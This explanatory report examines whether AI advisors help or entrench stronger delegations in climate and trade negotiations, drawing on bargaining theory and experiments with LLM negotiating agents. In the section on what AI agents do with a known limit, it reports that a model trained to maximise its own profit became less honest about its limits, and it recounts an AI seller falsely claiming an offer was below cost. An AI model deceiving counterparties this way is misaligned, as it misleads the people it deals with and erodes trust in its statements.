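# How AI Advisors Change Bargaining Power and Outcomes in Multilateral Negotiations

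## What delegations bargain with and what an AI advisor can do

In diplomacy, an AI advisor is a computer system that analyses a negotiation and recommends moves to one party, while people make the decisions. It may read thousands of pages of drafts, compare other countries' requests, and suggest wording or an exchange of concessions. Governments have begun to use such systems in multilateral negotiations, where many states write rules together on climate, trade and other matters. UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, reports that delegations from developed countries in particular are equipping their negotiators with them. Whether AI advisors help weaker delegations or entrench stronger ones is an open question. Nobody has yet measured their effect in real treaty talks, so any answer has to draw on bargaining theory, studies of past negotiations and experiments.

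Delegations to the same negotiation can differ greatly in size. At COP31, the UN climate summit that Turkey hosted in Antalya in November 2026, Eritrea and Nicaragua each registered three delegates, while Australia registered 835 and Turkey 2,950, according to the provisional lists in Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026). Negotiators had two weeks to seek consensus on more than 100 separate agreements (Carbon Brief, *Interactive*, 2026), and many of the meetings ran in parallel. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) recorded at least fifteen sessions on the timetable for one evening of the previous year's summit, more than a delegation of three could cover.

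A delegation of three also cannot read everything. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* puts the material at over 100,000 pages, or roughly 2,400 pages per person per day over fourteen days. Its writers run a startup that makes software for this problem, and no delegation needs every page, so the figure is best treated as an upper bound. The load seems to be growing. UN Today counts 27% more official documents and 21% more agenda items at the 2024 summit than at the 2015 summit.

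### How multilateral talks reach a decision

Most of the evidence comes from two settings. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the 1992 treaty under which nearly 200 countries negotiate on climate change, mainly at a yearly Conference of the Parties (COP). The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the body in which more than 160 members negotiate the rules of international trade and settle disputes over them.

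Both bodies work by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. The political scientist William Zartman, in the conference volume of Bendahmane and McDonald (1984), *International Negotiation*, described negotiation in general as "combining different positions into a single unanimous joint decision", which is almost literally what these bodies do. Panama and some others want majority voting at the climate talks, according to The Straits Times' *At COP31, Vanuatu slams ‘small group of states’ blocking climate progress* (2026).

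With so many parties, most countries negotiate in coalitions, which agree on a position and speak through one member. Examples are the Alliance of Small Island States and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, which include India and Saudi Arabia. Countries often belong to several coalitions, and coalitions sometimes split.

A text usually starts in a technical group, where delegates put square brackets around any disputed wording. Carbon Brief's *COP31 midway negotiations update* (2026) reported that halfway through the summit, many texts were still full of brackets and some topics had no formal draft. The chairs matter a great deal at that point, because a chair or the host country's presidency consults the parties in private and then issues its own text, which bundles many issues into one package. At COP30 in Brazil, the presidency took four disputed agenda items into its own consultations,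 which led to that summit's main political decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). When time is short, such a text comes close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the ability to make such an offer is called proposal power.

Much of this happens in closed meetings. In *Why we stay in the room*, Fiji's chief negotiator, Michael (2026), recalls consultations called at ten minutes' notice during the last days in Antalya. The Fijians went to all of them because they feared others would write key passages without them. Texts also arrive late. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write that the presidency released no new texts from Thursday until the early hours of Sunday, and opened the closing session that afternoon. Their account, written for the advocacy group Third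 World Network, relies on unnamed sources and sides with developing countries against the EU.

### Limits, surplus and trades

Negotiation analysis tries to give negotiators usable advice. James Sebenius's review article *Negotiation Analysis* describes the field as examining the interests behind the parties' stated positions and what each party could do without an agreement. Because it does not assume that the other side is perfectly rational or that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, it is a better guide to a climate summit than the more idealised parts of game theory.

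A party's best alternative is what it gets if the talks fail. This sets its reservation value, the worst terms it would accept rather than have no deal. Any terms that every party would accept form the zone of possible agreement. In an example from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, a job candidate would take $70,000 or more and an employer would pay up to $75,000, so the zone runs from $70,000 to $75,000. The $5,000 between the two limits is the surplus, the gain that a deal creates over the parties' best alternatives, and the salary they settle on divides it.

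In Antalya, the presidency proposed an overarching political decision, the "Antalya pact", which the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected in the final hours, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) recounts. Michael explains Fiji's reasons. The draft did not mention fossil fuels, and because each year's agreement becomes the starting point for the next, a weak text would have limited what the next summit could achieve. Without a deal, the 2023 promise to move away from fossil fuels still stood. For Fiji, then, no deal was better than the deal on offer. However, Michael is defending a decision that Fiji took part in, and Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its faults.

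Most treaty talks cover more than one issue, which allows deals that haggling over salary alone does not. Suppose an island state and a donor country disagree about how quickly the island can draw on a fund and how often it must report on the money. The numbers below show what each outcome is worth to each side.

| Outcome | Island state | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (best alternative) | 3 | 3 |
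| Meet halfway on both issues | 5 | 5 |
| Fast access, frequent reporting | 8 | 7 |

The island cares mostly about speed and the donor mostly about reporting. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to it, both do better than if they split the difference on every issue, and the surplus rises from 4 points to 9. Negotiators call this logrolling. Raiffa's *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003) states the general principle as "differences beget joint gains" and also applies it to parties who disagree about how likely an event is, or who differ in their patience or tolerance for risk. The handbook *International Negotiation* describes how twelve countries from both sides of the Cold War used a modest amount of logrolling to agree on the charter of a joint research institute. No representative liked every part of the charter, but each country preferred it to no agreement.

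Finding the better package is called creating value, and dividing it is called claiming value. Suppose the donor now asks the island to contribute to the fund's costs, and the two can transfer points like money. The island would still sign after paying up to 5 points, since it would keep at least the 3 points it would have had anyway. A donor that knows this limit can ask for nearly all 5 points, but one that has to guess may ask for less because it fears a refusal. The points the island keeps as a result are its information rent.

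The two activities interfere with each other. To find the trade, the island has to reveal that it cares most about speed, and the donor can then demand more in return for it. David Lax and James Sebenius call this the negotiator's dilemma in a chapter that is the basis of a University at Buffalo exercise. Tactics for claiming value make it harder to create, and a party that works openly to create value can be exploited. An AI advisor can help with both activities, so its effect on who gets what is not obvious.

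### Structural power and negotiating capacity

Delegations differ in structural power and negotiating capacity, which people tend to confuse. Structural power is leverage that comes from outside the talks, such as market size or wealth. Negotiating capacity is what a delegation can do in the talks with its staff, expertise, information and skill. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the leverage would survive if the delegation lost all its staff and files overnight. The EU would still be a market that exporters need, but its delegation would no longer know the details of the negotiating text.

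Structural power works largely through each country's best alternative to a deal. A country with a large home market loses little when a trade deal fails, while a small exporter may lose a great deal, and both know it. Under consensus, every country has the same right to object, but objecting is riskier for those that depend on others for aid, loans or trade. Chatterjee and Kung's sources allege that EU ministers used a "threatening tone" with one developing country in Antalya to win its support. The allegation is unconfirmed, but if something like this happened, reading documents better would not have helped that country much.

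Capacity is easier to build, and Klock and Castro (2022) use UNFCCC participant lists from 1995 to 2019 to examine three ways small delegations can stretch it. A country can fill seats with delegates from outside government, send experienced negotiators, or keep the same team together so that members can specialise and follow different sessions in parallel. Headcount alone is therefore a poor measure of capacity. A large delegation may also include people who are not there to negotiate. Brazil, for instance, gives some of its badges to NGOs. ecbi (2024), a training initiative for climate negotiators, attributes the growth of delegations to factors such as the pull of high-level delegates and the fear of missing out, rather than to workload. Staff at home probably matter more than the size of the delegation. Asad Rehman of Friends of the Earth, in e-mc2.gr's *Cop30 was meant to be a turning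 point*, says that the richest parties have people working on the climate talks all year round.

An AI advisor does much of what a delegation's staff do, but it doesn't directly change the size of a country's market. Cheap AI advice could therefore change outcomes considerably if they depend mostly on a delegation's capacity, but even excellent advice will have little effect if they depend mostly on structural power such as market size.

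### The tasks of an AI advisor

| Task | What the advisor produces | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Digest documents | Summaries, translations, lists of changes between drafts | Capacity |
| Map positions | A record of which country supports which wording | Capacity |
| Infer priorities and limits | Estimates of what others want most and where they would walk away | Capacity, and other parties' information rents |
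| Find trades and allies | Packages across issues, possible coalition partners | Capacity, and perhaps structural power |
| Draft text | Compromise wording, checks against earlier decisions | Capacity |
| Rehearse | Practice against a simulated opponent | Capacity |

The first task, mapping positions, is the most clearly useful to a delegation of three, particularly when final texts come out before dawn and the decision comes after lunch. It is also difficult, because the public record can mislead. Michael writes that many countries supported Pacific priorities in closed rooms, and that some of them argued against those priorities in wider settings. Even the number of countries supporting a proposal can be disputed. Michael says that more than 130 parties insisted on including the commitment to move away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung describe a claim that 130 countries backed a "roadmap"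 for that transition, and say it did not hold up once several large groups made clear that they did not back it. A delegate with friends in the right coalition might have settled the matter, but an AI system could not have done so from the official documents alone.

A computer may be able to find trades that staff cannot. The psychologist Dean Pruitt, in a comment in Bendahmane and McDonald's volume, argued that negotiators agree on a broad formula before the details because nobody can think about everything at once. Software has much less of this difficulty. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* suggests that AI could consider an enormous number of issues at once and find trade-offs that people miss. With over 100 agenda items, there should be many such trades, although ministries at home may not let their delegates make them.

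Most of these tasks don't change structural power. The search for allies is the most likely exception. One small country that refuses a text has little influence, but forty that refuse together can deny everyone else an agreement, which worsens the best alternative available to strong countries. An advisor might also suggest a route outside the talks, such as the one Vanuatu took when it secured an advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice in 2025. In both cases the advisor only identifies the option, and governments still have to persuade one another, hold the group together and accept the consequences of refusing. An advisor also can't give a delegation the presidency's proposal power or take its seat in a meeting when it has no one to send.

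### Advisors, delegates and intermediaries

The research also covers AI delegates, which make and accept offers on behalf of one party, and AI intermediaries, which serve all the parties and propose terms to them. INSEAD Knowledge, writing mainly about business, similarly separates assistance from automation, with a middle case in which the system bargains but a person approves the final deal. It also imagines a "black box" to which both sides confide their preferences without either learning the other's secrets. Raiffa had earlier described a human intermediary, a "neutral joint analyst", part mediator and part game theorist, who would help the parties find joint gains.

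Evidence about one kind of AI system does not necessarily apply to another. A negotiator can ignore an advisor's bad suggestion, but an AI delegate may already have accepted a bad offer on the negotiator's behalf. An AI intermediary could spare a weak party the negotiator's dilemma, provided the party trusts whoever runs the intermediary.

### Two hypotheses

The equalising hypothesis is that AI advisors narrow the gap between weak and strong delegations. The main argument for it is diminishing returns, since an advisor that can read and draft tirelessly adds much more to a team of three than to a team of three hundred. The World Economic Forum article quotes Cecilia Njenga, a director at the UNFCCC secretariat, who spoke similarly of a "potential to level the playing field".

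According to the entrenching hypothesis, AI advisors widen the gap between rich and poor delegations. Rich delegations may have better models, private archives to feed them and experts to catch their mistakes. UN Today acknowledges that AI could have an equalising effect, but warns that it may deepen the divide without deliberate training and access. A strong party's advisor could also widen the gap by estimating a weak party's reservation value. The weak party would then lose its information rent, and owning the same software may not restore it.

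A weaker country can gain from AI advice and still fall further behind. In the example above, suppose that advisors lead the two sides from the halfway deal to the better package, and that the donor then extracts a contribution of 2.5 points from the island. The island ends with 5.5 points and the donor with 9.5. Both have more than the 5 they would each have had under the halfway deal, but the donor now has 4 points more than the island. Researchers who measure only whether users did better would count this as a success for both sides.

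Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the argument. Bargaining theory can show who gains when limits become known, but only under its own assumptions. Statistical studies of climate talks can test whether countries with more capacity or structural power get outcomes closer to their starting positions (preference attainment), but these studies mostly cover a time before AI advisors existed. Histories of WTO coalitions can show whether better analysis ever led a stronger party to change its position. Experiments that assign advice at random are the only direct test of cause and effect, but they usually involve a few people who have little at stake and answer to no government. Contests between AI agents can measure how much better a stronger model does against a weaker one when no human judgment is involved. Reports on the tools in use show who has them and what they use them for,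 but they cannot show how the same talks would have ended without the tools, because each summit happens only once.

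## Bargaining theory: who gains when a counterparty's limits become known

The entrenching hypothesis rests partly on the claim that a weaker delegation loses when a stronger one learns the worst terms the weaker one would accept. In bargaining theory, this is true if the stronger party also makes the final offer, but much less true if both sides can propose terms. Coalitions have a further problem because their members have to trust one another's promises.

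### The Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational parties should each expect from a negotiation, and gave trade between two nations as one example. Let u₁ and u₂ be what a deal is worth to each party, and d₁ and d₂ what their best alternatives are worth. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

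Nash listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet and proved that only the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains meets them all. No other available deal may be better for both parties, and parties in identical positions must gain the same amount. Removing deals the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice. The outcome must also not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains.

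When the parties can transfer value between them, as they can with money, the solution splits the surplus equally. In the earlier example, the package was worth 8 points to the island state and 7 to the donor, and each had a best alternative worth 3. The package is therefore worth 9 points more than the two alternatives combined. Each party should end with 7.5 points, so the island transfers half a point to the donor. Now suppose the island has no other donor and its best alternative is worth 0. The surplus grows to 12, and the island ends with 6 points and the donor with 9. The island loses 1.5 points solely because its alternative is worse.

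Nash assumed that the parties are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. If every delegation had a perfect AI advisor, these assumptions would nearly hold, so the Nash solution is a reasonable guess at the outcome. The island without another donor would still get less.

### Patience and the order of offers

Nash's theory leaves out the process of bargaining. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models it as two players taking turns to propose how to divide a pie, which is worth less to them after each round of delay. If a slice eaten one round later is worth a fraction δ of the same slice now, the responder accepts any offer at least as good as waiting one round and then making the proposal. If the proposer's share is x, the responder's share of 1 − x must therefore equal δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer gets 67% when δ is 0.5 and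 53% when δ is 0.9, and the split approaches half and half as δ approaches 1.

Differences in patience matter more than the order of offers. If the players have different fractions, δ₁ and δ₂, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If a large state loses 5% of the value with each round of delay and a small state loses 20%, the large state gets 83% of the pie when it makes the first offer and 79% when the small state does. Rubinstein proved that if each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, a first proposer who loses less than the other player gets the whole pie.

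A small state can be the more impatient side for two reasons. It may need the money sooner, which an AI advisor can't change. Or its three delegates may be too exhausted to follow the text through another night. In that case, an advisor that reads the drafts for them makes delay easier for them to bear and should improve their terms.

How patient a party seems can matter as well as how patient it is. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between AI delegates from nine models. The patience that an agent's instructions told it to show had the strongest influence on how the surplus was divided, accounting for 90% of the variation that the study could explain. This setting was separate from the real cost of delay to the firm the agent represented. A government in a hurry could presumably feign patience too, but it would risk a delay that harms it.

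Alternating offers also require time to reply. When no time is left, the last proposal becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a rational responder accepts anything better than its best alternative. A COP presidency's late text comes close to such an offer, although parties can still refuse it, as some did in Antalya.

### Good deals that private information blocks

The models so far assume that both sides know everything. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what the object is worth to themselves. They proved that if the ranges of possible values overlap, so that the parties can't be sure a worthwhile deal exists, no bargaining procedure, even one with a mediator, can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. The result assumes that both sides take part voluntarily and that nobody outside subsidises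 them.

Sellers gain by overstating what an item is worth to them, and buyers gain by understating it. A procedure can reward both for honesty, but the rewards cost more than the deals bring in. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an outsider would have to contribute 16.7 on average to cover the shortfall, which equals the average gain from making all the worthwhile deals.

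Without that subsidy, the best procedure for this example completes a deal only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the smallest and account for only about 16% of the possible gains. A simple game achieves this result by having both sides name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. A rational seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 25, and a rational buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 8.3. A seller with a value of 40 therefore asks for 51.7 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers 48.3, so they don't trade, even though a price of 50 would have benefited both.

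The theorem concerns a single object, but treaty talks cover many issues. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) shows that two parties trading two assets can sometimes complete every worthwhile deal despite private information. If one party owns both assets, this is possible when they are substitutes but not when they are complements. The reverse is true if each party owns one. Private information may therefore block fewer deals at a climate summit than the theorem suggests, but it can still block some, and an AI advisor that uncovers the parties' limits could make those deals possible.

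### A fishing agreement

A large state wants to fish in a small state's waters and values the access at 100. The small state has a lowest price it will accept, perhaps set by what another country's fleet would pay. The large state doesn't know this price and considers every value between 20 and 80 equally likely. It makes one offer, which the small state can only accept or refuse.

An offer of p is accepted with probability (p − 20)/60 and, if accepted, gives the large state a gain of 100 − p, so its average gain is (100 − p)(p − 20)/60. This average gain is highest at p = 60. The small state accepts that offer if its lowest price is below 60, which happens two times in three. On average the large state gains 26.7 and the small state 13.3.

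The 13.3 is the small state's information rent. The large state's ignorance also wastes deals. A small state with a lowest price of 70 refuses the offer of 60, although both states would have gained from a deal at 85. An offer of 80 would always succeed, but the large state prefers a lower offer that sometimes fails. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not explain these lost deals, because the two states' ranges don't overlap.

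Now suppose an AI advisor uses budget papers, past agreements and speeches to work out the exact lowest price the small state would accept. The large state offers slightly more than that, and the small state accepts every time.

| What the parties know | Who makes the offer | Deals that occur | Large state's average gain | Small state's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state's limit is hidden | Large state | 2 in 3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
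| Both limits are known | Large state | All | 50 | 0 |
| Both limits are known | Neither alone; they split the surplus equally | All | 25 | 25 |
| Both limits are known | Small state | All | 0 | 50 |

Disclosure raises the total gain from 40 to 50 in all three cases, and who gets it depends on proposal power. The entrenching hypothesis is correct for the second row and the equalising hypothesis for the third, even though the information is the same in both.

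Small states' gains vary widely around the average of 13.3. While its limit is hidden, a state with a lowest price of 20 gains 40, one with a lowest price of 50 gains 10, and one with a lowest price above 60 gains nothing because it refuses the offer. The states with the worst alternatives therefore lose most from disclosure. The large state does slightly better with sole proposal power and no information (26.7) than with full information and an equal split (25), so it has a reason to decline any arrangement that gives it information in exchange for an equal say.

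Giving the small state the same advisor does not change the second row. The small state already knows its own limit, and learning that the large state would pay 100 does not help if it can only accept or reject an offer. That knowledge becomes useful when the small state can make a counteroffer or take the fish to another buyer. Equal access to AI therefore helps the weaker side only if it can also propose terms.

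### Rough estimates and wrong ones

A real advisor would not find the small state's exact lowest price. Suppose it can tell only whether that price is above or below 60. If it is below, the large state's best offer is still 60, which now always succeeds. If it is above, the best offer is 80. The two states always reach a deal. The large state gains 33.3 on average and the small state 16.7, both more than with no advisor.

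The small state benefits only while the advisor's estimate of its lowest price is crude, and a more accurate estimate leaves it worse off than no estimate at all. If the advisor can place that price in one of three equal bands, the large state offers the top of the band, and the average gains become 40 for the large state and 10 for the small one. With four bands, they are 42.5 and 7.5.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, prove a general version of this for a monopolist who learns something about its customers. Depending on what the monopolist learns, the result can be any division that leaves it no worse off than before, leaves customers with no loss, and doesn't exceed the total gain available. Applied to the fishing agreement, this means that partial information could leave the small state with anything from 0 to 23.3. The effect on the weak party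 therefore depends on what the strong party learns, not just on how much.

The bands are vague but always correct. Another advisor might give an exact price that is 10 too high half the time and 10 too low the other half. If the large state trusts this advisor and offers that price, the counterparty refuses half the time. Average gains fall to 20 for the large state and 5 for the counterparty, so an overconfident advisor leaves both worse off than no advisor. If the large state knows about the error and adds 10 to every offer, no deal fails and the average gains are 40 and 10. A delegation with experts who can judge how far to trust the software would therefore benefit much more from it than one that accepts its figures without question.

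### What AI agents do with a known limit

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had AI delegates play a very similar game, with a seller's cost and a buyer's value between 20 and 100. When the game allowed one offer and one reply, the agent making the offer took nearly all the surplus if both agents knew both limits, as in the fishing example. GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. When the agents knew only that some profitable price existed, those shares were 68.8% and 27.4%.

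Longer talks weakened this effect for several models. With six messages instead of two, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% when they started and 32.6% when they did not. Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% and 17.4%, so longer talks help only a party that uses them to make counteroffers. Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact information to the seller alone in the two-message game. When the buyer made the offer, sellers using nine of the ten models did the same or worse than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible.

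In the same experiments, more detailed disclosure did not always raise total gains. Agents swapping two kinds of goods learned either how the other side ranked the goods or exactly how much it valued them. Exact values raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72% to 86% of the maximum but lowered those of GPT-6 Sol agents from 98% to 91%. Several models used the extra detail to make counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. With ten kinds of goods, a game more like a climate summit, exact values improved the outcome for nine of the ten models because good swaps were harder to find.

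Two other experiments found that AI agents may not exploit what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model haggle over groceries for up to six rounds. Both sides named a price simultaneously and traded at the midpoint once the prices crossed, so neither could make a final offer. With all five models, the less-informed agent took most of the surplus, whereas standard theory for related games predicts that an agent who knows both limits will take most of it from one who knows only its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers who had only a range for the seller's limit took 70% of the surplus from sellers who knew both limits exactly.

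The offers explain much of this result. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of the trials, so not knowing the limit had the same effect as bargaining hard. Informed agents opened more softly and conceded more, though this may not last. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its own profit as an informed buyer, prices moved in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, and its statements about its own limit became less honest.

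In the second experiment, from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and their written reasoning showed that they understood it early and accurately. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse, because the seller gave the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return.

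All of these were AI delegates. A human negotiator who gets the same estimate from an AI advisor may be willing to use it. A weak delegation therefore shouldn't assume it is safe just because AI agents have been poor at exploiting what they know.

### Buying off a coalition

Information about limits has a different use against a bloc than against a single state like the fishing state. Suppose three states jointly demand a concession that is worth 4 to the first, 6 to the second and 15 to the third. Granting it would leave a large state 22 worse off. The bloc can hold out if one member leaves but fails if two do.

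A large state that knows these values offers the first state just over 4 and the second just over 6, in aid or market access, to drop the demand. Both accept, and the third state gets nothing. The large state spends just over 10 instead of the 22 the concession would have cost, saving nearly 12. The concession would have been worth 25 in total, so in this case better information prevented a deal that would have created value.

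Now suppose the large state knows only that each value could be as high as 15. To be sure of winning over two members, it would have to offer each of them 15. That costs 30, which is more than the 22 it would lose by conceding, so it concedes. Gambling on lower offers would help little, if at all. If every value from 0 to 15 is equally likely and the large state has to pay whoever accepts, approaching two members loses money on average at any price, and approaching all three saves an average of at most 0.7 of the 22. Such a bloc holds together largely because outsiders don't know how much each member cares, and an advisor that maps positions and infers priorities could reveal this.

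The price is 10 only if each member expects the others to stay. A state that believes the other two are about to leave will accept almost any offer, because it would get nothing by staying. Rumours of defection can therefore lower the price of breaking a bloc below what its members' real interests would suggest.

The third state has the most to lose and can try to save the bloc. If it promises the other two 12 in total once they win the concession, staying is worth 22 to them together, and buying them both off is no longer worthwhile for the large state. To set this amount, the third state needs to know what the large state also needs to know, which is what the others would accept and how much the large state would lose by making the concession. An AI advisor might supply this information. However, the other members have a reason to exaggerate how tempted they are to leave, so the third state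 also has to bargain within its own coalition.

Knowledge alone does not hold the bloc together. If the third state promises 6 to each partner, success is worth 10 to the first state, 12 to the second and only 3 to the third. The large state can then win over the first and third by offering them just over 13 in total. No other set of transfers solves the problem, because the concession would have to be worth 33 to the three states together for every pair to require at least 22, and it is worth only 25. The bloc holds only if the third state can credibly promise both to pay its partners and to refuse any offer made to itself. An advisor can calculate the right transfer, but the calculation does not make the promise credible. Stronger parties have split coalitions at the WTO.

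### Disguise

Parties react when they know someone is looking for their limits, but the examples so far treat the weak party's limit as a fixed fact that an advisor finds. The negotiator's dilemma already gives parties a reason to keep quiet, because the party that discloses bears the whole risk of exploitation, as Yang and Nyarko (2026) note in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*.

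Moderate exaggeration gives little protection against a capable advisor. In the game with simultaneous prices, every rational seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 25. Anyone who knows this rule can infer from a price of 51.7 that the seller's value is 40. The inference does no harm if the parties meet only once, but it matters if they negotiate again. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests this kind of inference by having AI agents work out a counterpart's reservation value and urgency from its prices and messages.

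A small state can disguise its limit more thoroughly by acting like a state with a better alternative. If this had no downside, every small state in the fishing example would behave like one with a lowest price of 80. The advisor would learn nothing, and the large state would go back to offering 60. But a state that poses this way has to turn down the offers that a state with a better alternative would turn down, and it may lose the deal. States that urgently need the money are least able to take that risk, and they also have the largest information rent to protect. A government also cannot easily disguise its published budget or its debts.

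A negotiator who hides its limit to get a better deal can also end up with no deal. Erdogan and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which an AI seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 25, claiming it was below cost. The buyer, who could have paid 26.6, concluded that the cost was probably above 25, and the talks ended without a deal. When a negotiation covers several issues, the parties can lose more, because they may also miss trades like the one between the island state and the donor.

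Negotiators can limit this damage by choosing when to disclose their constraints. Yang and Nyarko point out that a buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is being negotiated but can admit it once the price is fixed. If both sides must agree to any change, the seller can no longer use the deadline to raise the price, and the two sides can look for ways to improve the other terms. Parties to a treaty could do the same after settling the contentious numbers, provided they don't expect to reopen those numbers at the next summit.

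### Several interests at home

Assigning a small state one lowest price for fishing access is a simplification. Its finance ministry may want the licence fee, its fisheries ministry may worry about the stocks, and its coastal communities may want no foreign boats at any price. The state's lowest price depends on who prevails in cabinet, and it may not exist until the last night of the talks. An AI advisor that reads the fisheries minister's speeches could precisely estimate that ministry's limit, even though another ministry's limit ends up deciding the state's position.

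Knowing about such divisions may be more useful to a strong counterparty than knowing the price. As with the three-state bloc, an outsider may need to win over only the ministries whose consent decides the matter. Patrol boats for the fisheries ministry might cost a fraction of the cash needed to satisfy everyone. The same knowledge can also help the small state if the large one uses it to design an agreement that the small state's parliament will ratify.

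Domestic politics is another reason to expect the small state's average gain to be above zero. Few governments want to bring home a deal that is barely better than no deal. If the small state in the fishing example reliably refused any offer less than 10 above its lowest price, the large state would pay the extra 10, because it would still gain at least 10 from every deal. The small state would then gain 10 on average, even though the large state knew its limit exactly. But the small state has to convince the large state that it would refuse, for instance by binding itself in advance.

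## Theory of threats, promises and bluffs between AI-advised parties

A small state can get a good price even from a counterparty that knows its lowest acceptable price, provided it can publicly raise that minimum. Suppose the government in the fishing example would accept 50, but its parliament has passed a law against selling access for less than 90. The large state values the access at 100, so it gains 10 by paying 90 and nothing by refusing. The small state gains 40, even though the large state makes the only offer and the large state's AI advisor knows every relevant number.

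### Tying one's own hands

The law is a commitment, and the classic account of how commitments work is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet makes it true that the buyer won't pay more, so the buyer can say so honestly, and the truth is easier to prove than a lie.

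The tactic fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet or can undo it. The third party earns nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer it a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, a large state could try to win over the parliament that passed the fishing law.

Governments more often bind themselves through their delegates and public statements. A delegate whose instructions cannot change before the summit ends has a firm position, as long as the other side knows about the instructions. A minister who has told voters that a concession would be a betrayal has made it politically damaging to concede. This works only if voters can see both the demand and the outcome. Closed consultations therefore weaken the minister's commitment, and a counterparty may prefer them for that reason.

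Negotiators can also weaken a commitment by reinterpreting it. Schelling advises them to look for a reading of the other side's pledge that lets it concede without breaking the pledge. An AI advisor that can search years of speeches and draft compromise wording should be good at this, and it could also help a government escape a pledge of its own that it regrets.

Schelling supports all this with examples, not measurements. Schelling's later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, adds that five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations continually showed the idea at work. This is a good reason to take the tactic seriously, but it doesn't establish how often the tactic succeeds.

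### A difficult parliament as leverage

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes a national leader as playing a two-level game, bargaining with foreign governments while also negotiating with the parliament, ministries and interest groups whose approval the leader needs at home. Putnam calls the agreements that would win this approval the leader's win-set. A small win-set improves a leader's terms because the other side has to offer something that can pass. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam also suggests that, for the same reason, a debtor government that is weak at home should get better terms from its creditors than a secure one, other things being equal.

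A small win-set also makes negotiations more likely to fail. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but each failed because of domestic politics in one capital or the other.

Leaders can invent or exaggerate such constraints. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaining about them "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant to the end about stimulating the German economy, but he privately favoured the policy and used foreign pressure to get it past opponents at home. An AI advisor that relied on Schmidt's public statements would have misjudged his preference.

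### Cheap talk and lie detection

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect either side's payoff. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such statements can still carry information if the two sides want similar things. Suppose an island state knows how much it needs to repair storm damage, and a donor considers every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. The donor wants to give exactly what the island needs, and the island wants 10 more than that. If the donor believed exact figures, the island would always add 10.

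The donor can believe a vaguer claim. If the island says only whether its need is below or above 30, the donor gives the average for that range, which is 15 or 65. An island that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is halfway between the two grants, so it has no preference. Islands that need less prefer the smaller grant and islands that need more prefer the larger one, so no island has a reason to lie. If the island wanted at least 25 more than it needed, the donor could learn nothing from what it said. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) concludes more generally that cheap talk works better as preferences align.

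A claim about parliament is also cheap talk unless the other side can check it. Suppose a small state's government would accept 40 for its fishing rights but says that its parliament will reject anything below 80. The large state can pay 80 and gain 20 for certain, or offer 40 and gain 60 if the claim is a bluff and nothing if it is true. Paying 80 is better on average only if more than two thirds of such claims are true. The table shows what happens when an AI advisor checks them, with the small state's gain measured as what it receives above 40.

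| Share of claims that are true | Can the large state check? | Honest state's average gain | Bluffing state's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | No | 40 | 40 |
| 1 in 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Either | Yes, with 80% accuracy | 32 | 8 |
| Either | Yes, perfectly | 40 | 0 |

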